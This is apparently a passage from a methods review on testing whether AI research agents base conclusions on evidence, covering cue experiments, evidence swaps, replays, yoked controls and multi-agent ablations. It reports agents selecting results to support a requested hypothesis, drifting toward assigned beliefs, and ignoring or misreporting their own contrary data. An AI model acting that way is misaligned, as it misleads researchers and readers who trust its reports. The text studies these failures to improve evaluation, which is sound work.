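Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, built such an experiment around data with a known answer. They simulated the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had been through a merger, and asked 14 models what the mergers did to prices. The standard method compares changes over time:

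effect = (price after − price before, merged hospitals) − (price after − price before, other hospitals)

In the simulated data, the effect begins late and differs between groups, so the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. Including the early months in the average, for instance, would make the effect look smaller. Allen and Peterson kept the data and the question fixed and added cues about which outcome was desired, without stating any belief about the truth. They report that the models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift their conclusions.

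That would be a serious problem for anyone who chooses an agent by its benchmark scores. But a model that is rarely right has few correct answers to abandon, so a comparison of how often models abandon correct answers has to account for each model's initial accuracy.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers, though they are for an instruction rather than a hint about the result someone hopes for. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both since superseded, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, with conflicting results. Each agent ran the full analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second opened by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured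 tougher immigration laws. The third told it to try defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported, out of 20 | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Request for supporting results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The estimates changed much less than Claude Code's verdicts. Under the request, the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Someone checking only the coefficients would therefore have found little wrong. The stated belief serves as a rough placebo because it also added text in favour of the hypothesis, but changed the verdicts no more than chance could explain.

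Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example significant negative effects on at least four of six survey questions. Under the request, eight of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule ended in support.

The reported counts also imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule under the request ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Writing down a rule was therefore not enough protection. An agent that expects to report support can choose an easy rule. Claude Code used strict rules of the four-out-of-six kind in only two plans under the request, compared with six under the neutral prompt.

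Claude Code was following an instruction more than a cue, since the prompt told it to select favourable results. Selecting results this way misleads readers if the report presents the outcome as a fair test. Codex mostly did not comply with the same instruction.

### When a stated belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used largely the same immigration data and found that a belief alone could change an agent's results. They gave Claude Code, running the older Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view. Both versions included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither version specified a particular result. Twenty agents received each version. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

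The two groups' average reported effects differed by 0.020, in the direction of their assigned beliefs. Among human teams with opposing views on immigration, the difference was 0.028. Miao and colleagues then randomly shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The groups still differed by 0.008, which can't reflect a real effect. Similar differences appeared for questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria, and when Codex with GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Code.

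The logs of the immigration runs show how this happened. In the first round, pro- and anti-immigration agents obtained almost the same results. When a simple model gave a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls. Pro-immigration agents also used the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive effects, more than the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. The gap between the groups grew over the ten rounds, and again when the agents chose which result to report.

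Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had far less opportunity to drift in this way because they wrote a research plan before seeing results, while Miao and colleagues' agents designed each round after looking at the last one. The studies also used different models and measures. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, which hides any bias in choosing which one to report, and they compared one belief with none instead of comparing two opposing beliefs. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

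Reading the finished reports would not have exposed the effect, because the agents' choices suited their assigned beliefs but were each defensible alone. Across all four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses, and the differences given above come only from analyses that passed. At least two of three human experts approved 31 of 40 sampled analyses.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with other acceptable analyses of the same data. They collected 4,392 that agents had run on the immigration question under positive, negative and neutral views. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this collection and t₀ is the reported result, their "m-value" is

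m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

A result at the edge of the range has a small m-value. If people reported typical analyses, about 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human analyses of this question had one. Rebuilding the collection with Codex instead of Claude Code gave the same classification for 93% of the reports that fell below 0.05 with either collection, so the measure doesn't depend entirely on one agent. But a small m-value shows only that an analysis is unusual. If most agents overlook the same flaw in the survey, an analysis that corrects it will also have a small m-value.

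## Testing whether the evidence drives the conclusion

Unlike tests with planted cues, which change only the wording, this test changes only the measurements to see whether the conclusion changes too.

Suppose the agent in the ion task has made its white solid and now calls the tool that heats it in water. The experimenter controls what the tool returns.

| Reading | What it supports | A sound response |
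| --- | --- | --- |
| The solid stays | Silver | Report silver |
| The solid dissolves | Lead | Report lead |
| "Heater fault, no reading" | Nothing | Use another test, or say the question is open |
| One portion dissolves fully in hot water, another dissolves fully in ammonia | Lead and silver, in conflict | Repeat the tests, or report the conflict |

Swapping the vial is a better way to produce the second row than editing the text of the heating result, because the software then calculates every later reading from the new contents. After a text edit, the ammonia test would still point to silver, so an agent that kept to silver might have weighed its evidence well.

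### When the agent already knows the answer

Zhang and Li's Claude agents kept their original answer in 30% of the runs with reversed evidence. To test whether memory was responsible, Zhang and Li took ten of the gene questions and replaced every gene symbol, in the question and in the data, with an opaque identifier. Accuracy without the data fell towards chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The same agents now followed the reversed evidence. Evidently they could read the data all along but had given more weight to what they remembered about the genes, though ten questions is a small set.

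Some of the failures with missing evidence came from the answer format. When Zhang and Li removed the relevant data, agents in Claude Code chose the expected option less often if the answer choices included "the provided data are insufficient". Adding that option did not change accuracy on the intact data. Without that option, the test partly measures whether an agent will break the format to say that the data are insufficient.

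An agent can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. On a harder benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, the Claude agents got almost nothing right by the official score. But when the data were edited, their answers matched the edits about as often as two reruns without edits agreed with each other.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an informal test using evidence that contradicts a chatbot's prediction. A YouTuber, FatherPhi, asked ChatGPT what happens when someone holds a pen level with both hands and lets go of one end, and it predicted that the free end would swing down. He then showed it live video of the pen staying level, and ChatGPT replied that the pen had rotated as expected. Gemini and Grok struggled in similar ways. The article rules out a problem with vision because the chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand. But they could do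 that from a single frame, and detecting movement takes several, so a better control would be to ask them about the same video without first asking for a prediction.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems in a scientific agent's evidence into types. One type is unreliable data, such as anomalous measurements, implausible scales and samples that are too small, and another is sources that contradict each other. The distinction matters for scoring because a good agent should discard a physically impossible reading but investigate two plausible readings that conflict.

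### Removing one result from a run

An experimenter can change a single result in a recorded run and let the agent continue from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents listed at one step, reuses everything before that step and replays the rest. It attributes any later difference to the missing document, which is justified only if the agent would otherwise have continued in the same way. The experimenter therefore also needs replays with nothing deleted.

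*DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that trace a fault in a data system back to its cause, and measures whether they inspect the records that lead to it. Since an agent can open a record without using it, the study reran each task and, when a tool call first exposed a key record, replaced the record with a notice of restricted access. The diagnoses changed only modestly. That could mean that the agents had not depended on those records, or that other records contained the same information. The study also did not repeat the runs without this change to measure how often diagnoses vary anyway, and it claims no causal dependence. It suggests a stronger test that replaces the record with a decoy. If the decoy pointed to a different cause, an agent that used it would reach a specific wrong answer, as with an altered law.

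A replay can also reveal the removed evidence through the model's earlier comments. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studies models that call image tools, such as cropping, while they reason. It replaces the returned image with a corrupted one of the same shape, such as a random crop. The model then has to write new comments, because its original ones describe the clean image. Likewise, a replay of the ion task that keeps the sentence "the solid did not dissolve, so this is silver" still contains the heating result.

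### Giving one agent's data to another

An agent that chooses its own experiments may do well because it collected good data or because choosing made it test its ideas. A yoked control separates these explanations by giving the same data to a second agent that did not choose the experiments. Psychologists had already used this design to study human learning when *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o had to work out three kinds of hidden system.

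| Hidden system | What the agent could ask | Score without written analysis | Score with free written analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program that turns a list of integers into one integer | What is the output for this list? | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| A rule that generates strings of letters | Does the rule allow this string? | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| An equation for how much a consumer values a basket of goods | Which of these two baskets is worth more? | 34.8 | 38.0 |

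The equation for the baskets is

U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where xᵢ is the quantity of good i, and the agent has to find the weights aᵢ and the exponent r. Some questions are useless here. Two units of everything beat one unit of everything whatever the weights are. Comparing three apples and one pear with one apple and three pears, on the other hand, reveals which fruit has the larger weight.

When GPT-4o saw only random examples, its scores stopped improving after about ten. A Bayesian program, which updates the probability of each candidate rule, kept improving up to 100 examples. When GPT-4o started with ten random examples and then asked its own questions, it improved on all three tasks. For the strings, one reason is that the random examples were all strings the rule allows, so they never showed what it forbids. For a rule with equal numbers of As and Bs and twice as many Cs, GPT-4o asked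 about ABBBCCCC and learned that the rule doesn't produce it.

So the questions gave it better data in at least that case. When Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the questions and answers as passive data, it scored lower than when it had asked the questions itself, again on all three tasks. The Bayesian programs didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's data either. With the same data, Llama-3.3-70B did about as well as it did with random examples, or slightly better, but consistently worse than it did with its own questions.

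Geng and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes from choosing experiments. But the yoked GPT-4o also lacked the analysis that the first run had written along the way. In the table, such analysis adds 3 to 11 points for an agent that asks its own questions, though some of that gain may come from better questions. A closer control would give the yoked agent the results in the same small batches and let it write its own analysis after each. The study still shows that the same model can do better or worse with the same evidence. However, its systems had no noise, and another version of GPT-4o graded the programs and the strings.

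### Eight kinds of laboratory work

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic work. Their framework, Corral, covers eight domains and more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. In the other, it makes tool calls in a structured format that the software reads directly. The table gives average scores out of 100 at the easiest level of each domain, first with ReAct and then with structured calls.

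| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating a material's properties | 53 / 80 | 7 / 13 | 7 / 60 |
| Placing a molecule on a catalyst surface | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Training a model to predict formation energies | 73 / 100 | 73 / 53 | 0 / 80 |
| Operating an atomic force microscope | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
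| Finding a molecule's structure from spectra | 42 / 25 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Identifying ions in solution | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
| Inferring a hidden network of resistors | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |

The first four domains mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure. The last three require it to form hypotheses and choose between them. Scores there are usually lower, and they fall as the problems grow. Claude's ReAct score fell from 60 to 28 when there were 15 or more candidate ions instead of three to five.

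### What counts as ignored evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn just over 600 ReAct traces into graphs. The model labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment or commitment to an answer, then drew links between steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. A program searched the graphs for patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to anything later, and the 68% figure given earlier is based on this definition. In 53% of traces, the agent stated a hypothesis it never tested. In 26%, the agent moved to a new hypothesis in response to evidence against an earlier one.

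In one trace, Claude had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and was given a list of 20 candidates, including the right one. It wrote that it would focus on the listed candidates with methyl ester groups, then tried methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which is C₁₆H₁₂O₂ and so can't have been on the list. In another trace, the simulated spectrum of Claude's candidate had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that the compound therefore wasn't the isopropyl ester it had proposed, but submitted that ester anyway, on the grounds that simulated spectra are approximate.

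The 68% is harder to interpret than these examples. A trace counts if a single result goes unused, so longer traces are more likely to count. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving each result unused, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one unused result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Claude had the highest rate, at 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, but it also scored much better and tended to make more tool calls. The rate was also higher in domains with a set procedure (82%) than in those that depend on testing hypotheses (60%). Under the instructions, every tool result counted as evidence, including the output of routine steps such as copying a file.

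The labelling rules may have added to the count. Claude had to leave out uncertain links and could not link evidence directly to a later test, so an agent that saw a result and sensibly ran the next test without writing a judgment in between would appear to have ignored the result. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time, but they seem to have checked only the labels and links Claude had made. Such a check can't find the links Claude missed, which are what the measure counts.

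The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents used contradictory evidence to change their output, which is how Science News reports it. A fairer comparison is with traces where a contradiction led to no revision. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o the figures were 21% and 24%. N.M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an AI refuses to change its hypothesis even when the evidence is clear, but Claude's figures are more mixed.

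The paper is also inconsistent about how often contrary evidence led to a revision. An appendix puts the rate at 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's, but the table it refers to gives the 41% and 21% above. The table's averages roughly match the headline figures, so the lower rates probably come from an earlier version of the analysis.

All three models are now old, and apparently no one has published a rerun on newer ones. Science News says that models trained to reason step by step remain untested, but GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three tested, is such a model. Zhang and Li measured the problem differently, but their results on newer Claude models suggest that it persists in some form.

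### How much depends on the model

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in success came from the model and how much from the scaffold. They first gave each model short quizzes on the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. From the answers they estimated an ability θ, using

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty gets the question right 73% of the time. They then predicted success on the full tasks, in a form that comes down to

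log-odds of success = baseline + knowledge + reasoning + scaffold + tool descriptions + domain and level + individual task

The abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. The body of the paper attributes the same 41.4% to reasoning ability alone. An appendix combines knowledge and reasoning as "model identity" and reports 45.2%, with an uncertainty range from 41.4% to 48.8%. Most likely, 41.4% is the share for reasoning ability, and the abstract attributes it to the base model because ability is a property of the model. The lower end of the appendix's range is also 41.4%, which may be a coincidence or an error.

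However, the ability estimate is separate for each domain, so it reflects how hard the domain is as well as how able the model is. All three models got 95% of the reasoning questions on molecular simulation right, but none got more than 31% on spectra. Some of the variance credited to the model may therefore come from differences between domains.

The 1.5% also understates the scaffold's effect on one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0 on catalyst surfaces with ReAct and 100 with structured calls. Badly formatted responses affected 41% of its traces. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of their statistical model, and the scaffold's share was small in all of them. But none of the versions let the scaffold's effect differ between AI models, so they average a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B with small or opposite effects on the others. The result also covers only two simple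 scaffolds and may not hold for more elaborate ones.

### Continuing a recorded run

The trace labels only describe what happened in a run. In a separate experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues intervened by giving agents part of an earlier run to continue. They used successful and failed runs from tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. From each run, they kept either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The software repeated the recorded tool calls to restore the laboratory to the matching state, and the new agent continued without being told that the earlier steps came from another run. Each condition had 15 trials.

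When agents had to train a model to predict formation energies, giving them one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate above normal, and giving them steps from a failed run did little harm. On the ion, spectra and synthesis planning tasks, early successful steps didn't help, and success rose only when agents received almost the whole run. On the ion and spectra tasks, receiving almost all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less.

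Ríos-García and colleagues take the first of these results as a sign that better context can't repair weak reasoning, and the last as a sign that wrong reasoning anchors the agent. Both interpretations are plausible, but the experiment changes too much at once to establish them. An almost complete successful run already contains the decisive readings, so finishing it may take little reasoning, whereas a failed run may lack them. In the ion task, the failed run has also used up some of the limited sample, so the new agent may not have enough left for the test it needs.

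Two further conditions would help. The first would give agents the readings from a failed run without the reasoning, along with a fresh supply of sample. If they then recovered, the written reasoning had been preventing recovery. The second would keep the failed reasoning but add the decisive reading, to test whether agents act on it.

The study also reports that, in these domains, the chance of succeeding on every attempt falls below 5% by four to six attempts. This adds little information beyond the success rates, because an agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, has a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

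### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig changed the conditions after the agents had finished, to see whether their explanations still held. He ran 28 episodes of the muon and electron task, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, using four prompts that gave the agents different amounts of help. All three models have since been replaced. He looked for episodes in which the result held up on the agent's own data but the explanation did not, a pattern he calls "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

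| Prompt | Claude episodes with the pattern | Gemini episodes with the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure, with fixed distances | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two background claims, one of them false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

That makes four of 20 for Claude and three of eight for Gemini. Eulig presented the work at ICML, and the abstract on the conference website gives four of eight for Gemini. The difference is probably one episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed near-perfect separation of the particles at 10 metres. The separation at that distance, recomputed from the agent's own data, was barely better than chance, so the full paper counts the episode as a plain failure.

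In the three Claude episodes under the open question, described earlier, agents measured early light within each event's own time range. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, with medians of 114 and 14, so a few late stray photons stretched the range of an electron event and left most of its light in the first part. The agents had largely measured the number of photons, which is why the difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both particles produced about four. Each agent used early light as a secondary measure and led with another, such as the photon count.

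The agent in the fourth Claude episode, like the others in its group, rejected the false background claim. It then chose the spread of arrival times as its main measure and argued that the geometry of a muon's track alone produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. So an agent that corrects a planted error can still ignore its own data later.

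In Eulig's test for such explanations, the experimenter turns the explanation into a prediction about which particle should have the larger value at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then compares the prediction with the simulation. In one episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons produce a broad shower of particles, so their arrival times should always vary more. But in its own data, muon arrival times varied more at 20 and 25 metres. This check flags four of the seven episodes. To catch the other three, someone who already knows the correct measure has to compute it on the same data, which a researcher working on an open problem can't do.

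Eulig devised both checks after he classified the episodes, so the result of seven out of seven is not a detection rate. He also classified them alone. A wrong explanation can pass the test if it happens to predict correctly at the new distance. Users would also need to know how often the test flags sound explanations.

The five-step procedure seems to have helped Claude and not Gemini, but the Gemini agents also ran in a different scaffold, with only one episode per model and prompt. The procedure also fixed the distances at 10, 20 and 25 metres, so Claude may have avoided the error simply because it had to look at the distant data. The study does establish that the error occurs. When given the correct measure, all five Claude agents used it properly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres, so they could check several distances when the task led them to.

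### Combining traces with interventions

A trace may leave out whatever influenced the answer. An intervention shows whether the answer depended on the evidence, but not where the agent went wrong. Suppose the experimenter swaps the vial containing silver for one containing lead, and the agent still reports silver. The trace may show which of three failures occurred, each needing a different remedy: the agent never heated the solid, heated it and went straight to an answer, or noted that it dissolved and blamed impure water.

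*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) similarly argues that large audits of traces can report that agents ignore evidence, but can't locate the source of the failure when the true answer is unknown. In the paper's own tests, agents had to experiment on a simulated biological network with a hidden fault, diagnose the fault and design a repair. The agents could repair networks that they couldn't explain. Because the experimenters knew the fault, they could test the steps of the diagnosis separately. The models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a full experimental record, but they failed to work out which readings each candidate fault would produce. A label such as "evidence ignored" would not have distinguished this failure from carelessness.

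A test can also change the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a statement that contradicts it and lets the agent continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the original step may not have affected it. But the answer may also stay the same because a careful agent noticed that the new statement conflicts with its readings and corrected it. In the ion task, an agent might read "the solid dissolved" in its notes, check the log and find that it didn't, which is what a scientist should do. An evaluator can distinguish that agent from one that never used its notes only by reading the new trace.

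Anyone grading these runs needs to know which evidence the agent received. Zhang and Li gave language-model judges condensed versions of the agents' analyses, including any statements that evidence was missing. They calculated how often a run that followed the reversed data got a higher grade than one that ignored it, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The rate was 0.12 for a judge from the agents' own model family and 0.10 for a GPT judge. Both judges graded against the original answer key, so they marked down the agents that had read the data correctly. When told to check whether the answer followed from the evidence, the judges instead preferred the runs that followed the reversed data.

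## Finding where the reasoning happens in a multi-agent system

In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt, so a message between them can contain evidence, a cue or both. Suppose three model calls split the ion task. A theorist proposes which ions are in the vial, a technician runs the tests and a critic reviews the result. The theorist first answers lead, the critic objects, and the theorist changes its answer to silver, which is correct.

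The critic may have noticed that the solid did not dissolve in the hot water. Its role description may instead have included an instruction to check for confusion between silver and lead, in which case whoever wrote the prompt supplied the useful idea. Or the critic may have written only "Are you certain?", and any expression of doubt would have sent the theorist back to its log.

Swapping the vial would show that the system as a whole depends on its readings, but not which agent did the reasoning. Comparing models inside one fixed scaffold doesn't identify that agent either. Albert's five roles, for instance, were the same for every model, so we can't tell from its scores what each role added.

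### One agent with the same budget

A system of several agents makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra attempts help, as they did in Albert's best-of-three scores, even if the agents share no useful information. The first comparison should therefore be with a single agent that has the same number of tokens and can use them for repeated attempts.

Smith (2026, *The Little Scientist*) ran a comparison of this kind on a system he had built to imitate the scientific method. The system's task was to write a program that finds the short DNA pattern that a given protein binds to. A Scientist agent stated a hypothesis, predicted the score, changed the program and then reconciled the prediction with the result. When progress stalled, a second agent, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, received two starting points: a new assumption and an idea from another discipline.

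The system produced a program that averaged 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smith then tested whether the method was responsible for the improvement. He compared ten versions of the system on a small benchmark of 15 proteins, using GLM-4.7, which newer models have since replaced. He ran each version ten times, with 15 scored programs per run. For the baseline, he collected 202 single attempts and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them. The table shows nearly all the versions.

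| Version | Average best score after 15 programs | Difference from full scaffold | Compared with 15 single attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | – | Worse |
| Score-only feedback | 0.832 | +0.038 | Worse |
| No predictions | 0.843 | +0.049 | About the same |
| No causal model (running notes on what works and why) | 0.849 | +0.055 | About the same |
| No reconciliation | 0.854 | +0.060 | Borderline or better |
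| No scaffold | 0.846 | +0.052 | About the same |
| No scaffold, score-only feedback | 0.811 | +0.017 | Worse |
| Floor prompt (the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt) | 0.890 | +0.095 | Better |
| Best of 15 single attempts | 0.846 | +0.052 | – |

The baseline matches the number of scored programs, not tokens. A full-scaffold run used about 111 million tokens, while 15 single-agent attempts used about 15 million. With equal tokens, the single agent would have had more than 100 attempts, and the full scaffold would have looked even worse by comparison. A floor-prompt run used only 6.9 million tokens, enough for about seven single-agent attempts, so its lead would have grown with equal tokens.

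However, the floor prompt has no baseline of its own, because Smith collected single attempts only with two longer prompts. Its lead might therefore come from the shorter prompt instead of from revising earlier work. That explanation is less likely because the reported gains imply that floor-prompt runs started at about 0.775, between the single-attempt averages for the two longer prompts (0.764 and 0.780), and took the lead later. The floor prompt also had no lead on a separate benchmark of 53 proteins, where the best program from any of its runs scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full scaffold and 0.876 for the best single attempt.

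Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and do not reason their way to new knowledge. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the prescribed steps between attempts added nothing measurable on this task with this model. Each attempt used about a million tokens, so the model could have done plenty of reasoning within an attempt.

Repeated attempts by the model alone are also the right baseline when different systems solve different problems. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that now has a successor, on 198 difficult science questions. Alone, the model answered 159 correctly. Inside each of three harnesses, it solved between 8 and 13 of the questions it had missed alone, but failed on between 18 and 36 that it had got right. At least one of the four systems solved each of 175 questions. To judge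 whether combining the systems helps, that total should be compared with the total from four attempts by the model alone, which would also have solved some questions that one attempt missed.

### Removing one part at a time

Taking the critic out of the ion task removes its remarks, a model call, a block of text from the theorist's prompt and the obligation to answer an objection. If the score changes, any of these removals could have caused it.

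In Smith's study every removal raised the score, the opposite of his preregistered prediction. But ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so only the floor prompt's lead over the full scaffold is clear. Some of the other differences also existed from the start. Judging from the reported gains, runs without the scaffold began at about 0.804 and full-scaffold runs at about 0.768. The gap ended at 0.059, so well over half of it existed before any agent had learned from a result.

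The best direct evidence concerns the predictions, because Smith could check them. The actual score fell inside the agent's predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on the version. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve during a run. The traces contained hypotheses, predictions and post-mortems in the proper order, but leaving out the predictions did no measurable harm.

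Removing one part at a time can also mislead when the parts interact. Replacing detailed feedback with only a score coincided with a higher result under the full scaffold (0.832 against 0.794) but a lower one without it (0.811 against 0.846). Testing only one of these conditions would lead to the wrong general conclusion about feedback. Even this comparison is uncertain, because an appendix says the ordinary no-scaffold version also had score-only feedback, contradicting the main text. Although Smith calls the Kuhn agent unnecessary, no version removed it alone, so the study doesn't show what its only additional agent contributed.

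Zhou and colleagues deleted the tool descriptions and related instructions from the prompt, which removed both the tools and the text about them. Kimi K2.6 (since replaced) then attempted 30 competition maths problems four times each in a harness called OpenCode. Correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 of 120. The model now solved 29 problems on all four attempts but never solved the remaining one, so the number of problems solved at least once fell from 30 to 29.

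The tools may have distracted the model, or the shorter prompt may have helped by itself. Keeping the tool descriptions but adding that the tools are switched off would help separate these explanations. If accuracy rose as much as it did after the deletion, the tools rather than the prompt's length were the problem.

Their memory test has a similar flaw, because they both let agents keep notes from earlier problems and instructed them to use those notes. Memory helped Qwen in OpenCode and hurt it in the other two harnesses. Giving agents the same instructions with an empty memory would show the effect of the instructions alone. The researchers also warn against assuming a message is useful because an agent read it. In one combination, Kimi opened a guide to mathematical procedures on every attempt at the science questions, and its accuracy fell.

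### Being told that something has changed

A notification can trigger the right step without containing the answer. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a blicket detector, a device from experiments with young children. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since replaced), had five objects and had to report which were blickets and whether the detector needed all of them or any one. In the hardest condition, objects A and B together lit the detector at first. After a set number of activations, the rule changed without warning, and the detector needed C, D and E together.

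The bare model received only a description of the task. The next version added a context graph, which divides the work into four stages (single objects, combinations, evaluation, verification) and gives a goal and advice for each. The last version also had a monitor, a smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that read a summary of the agent's progress and judged whether a rule that used to work had stopped working. If the monitor decided it had, the software told the agent that "the causal rule appears to have changed" and added a stage with instructions to retest every object.

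Each version played 50 episodes.

| Episodes out of 50 | Bare model | Context graph | Graph and notifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered before the rule changed (always correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered after the change with no further activation (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Activated the detector under the new rule | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Correct answers among those in the row above | 22 (73%) | 31 (94%) | 41 (95%) |
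| Correct answers in total | 35 | 34 | 45 |

Alderete and colleagues credit the graph with 94% of the improvement in reasoning, because accuracy in the fourth row rose by 20.6 points with the graph and by only another 1.4 points when notifications were added. But adding the graph did not increase the total number of correct answers, while adding notifications increased it by 11. Both results are correct, but the 94% figure excludes every episode that ended before the agent activated the detector again.

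This filter also makes the fourth row hard to interpret. Under the new rule, the detector lights up only if C, D and E are all on it, so the row includes only agents that have already found a set that works. They then only have to remove the unnecessary objects. In all eight of its errors, the bare model named all five objects. The graph's advice to compare different groupings addresses this mistake, so the improvement may come from the advice rather than the graph structure. Giving the bare model the same advice in plain text would test that.

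The notifications mainly changed how often agents stopped too early. Alderete and colleagues explain that, without a notification, the agent often submitted its old answer right after the rule changed, before seeing any evidence of the change. But the monitor read only the agent's own record, so it could not detect a change before that record showed one. Either some of these agents had already seen the old pair fail and reported it anyway, which would be a failure of reasoning, or the notified agents kept testing because of something other than a correct detection.

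An earlier run fits the idea that the notified version simply tested for longer. In that run, the rule changed only after five activations, so agents could finish before the change. The bare model got all 50 episodes right, the graph version 45 and the notified version 42. The notified version continued past the change in 19 episodes, compared with 4 for the graph version and 3 for the bare model. Every agent that activated the detector after the change found the new rule, which was easier in this run.

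In the notified version, a rule-change alert came before every successful adaptation, and Alderete and colleagues call the alert necessary for adapting. It can't be necessary in general, since without any alert the bare model adapted in 22 episodes and the graph version in 31. An agent needs to see the old rule fail before it can adapt, and the same failure sets off the monitor.

So the controls don't show whether the improvement came from better inference or from being told about the change. The system did detect the change from its own data, but people wrote the question given to the monitor, which included the hypothesis that a rule might change. Four further versions would help: the notification without the graph, a neutral notice at the same moment ("the session is continuing"), a plain request to keep testing, and a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the neutral notice worked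 as well as the real one, the timing would be enough to produce the improvement. But a notification doesn't always help. When the detector lit up only 70% of the time, a notification about unreliable results appeared in 77% of episodes, but accuracy stayed at about 75% in all three versions.

### Changing the messages and keeping the roles

Replacing a message disturbs a multi-agent system less than removing a role does, because the number of calls and the length of the prompts stay the same. In the ion task, when the vial contains silver, the experimenter can intercept the critic's messages to the theorist.

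| What the theorist receives | If the answer is still as accurate |
| --- | --- |
| An equally long restatement of the procedure, in the same doubtful tone | The critic's content wasn't needed |
| A critic's message from another run with a silver vial | The critic's reading of this run's log wasn't needed |
| A critic's message from a run with a lead vial | The theorist checked the message against the log, or ignored it |
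| The critic's own message, labelled as the technician's | The role name wasn't needed |

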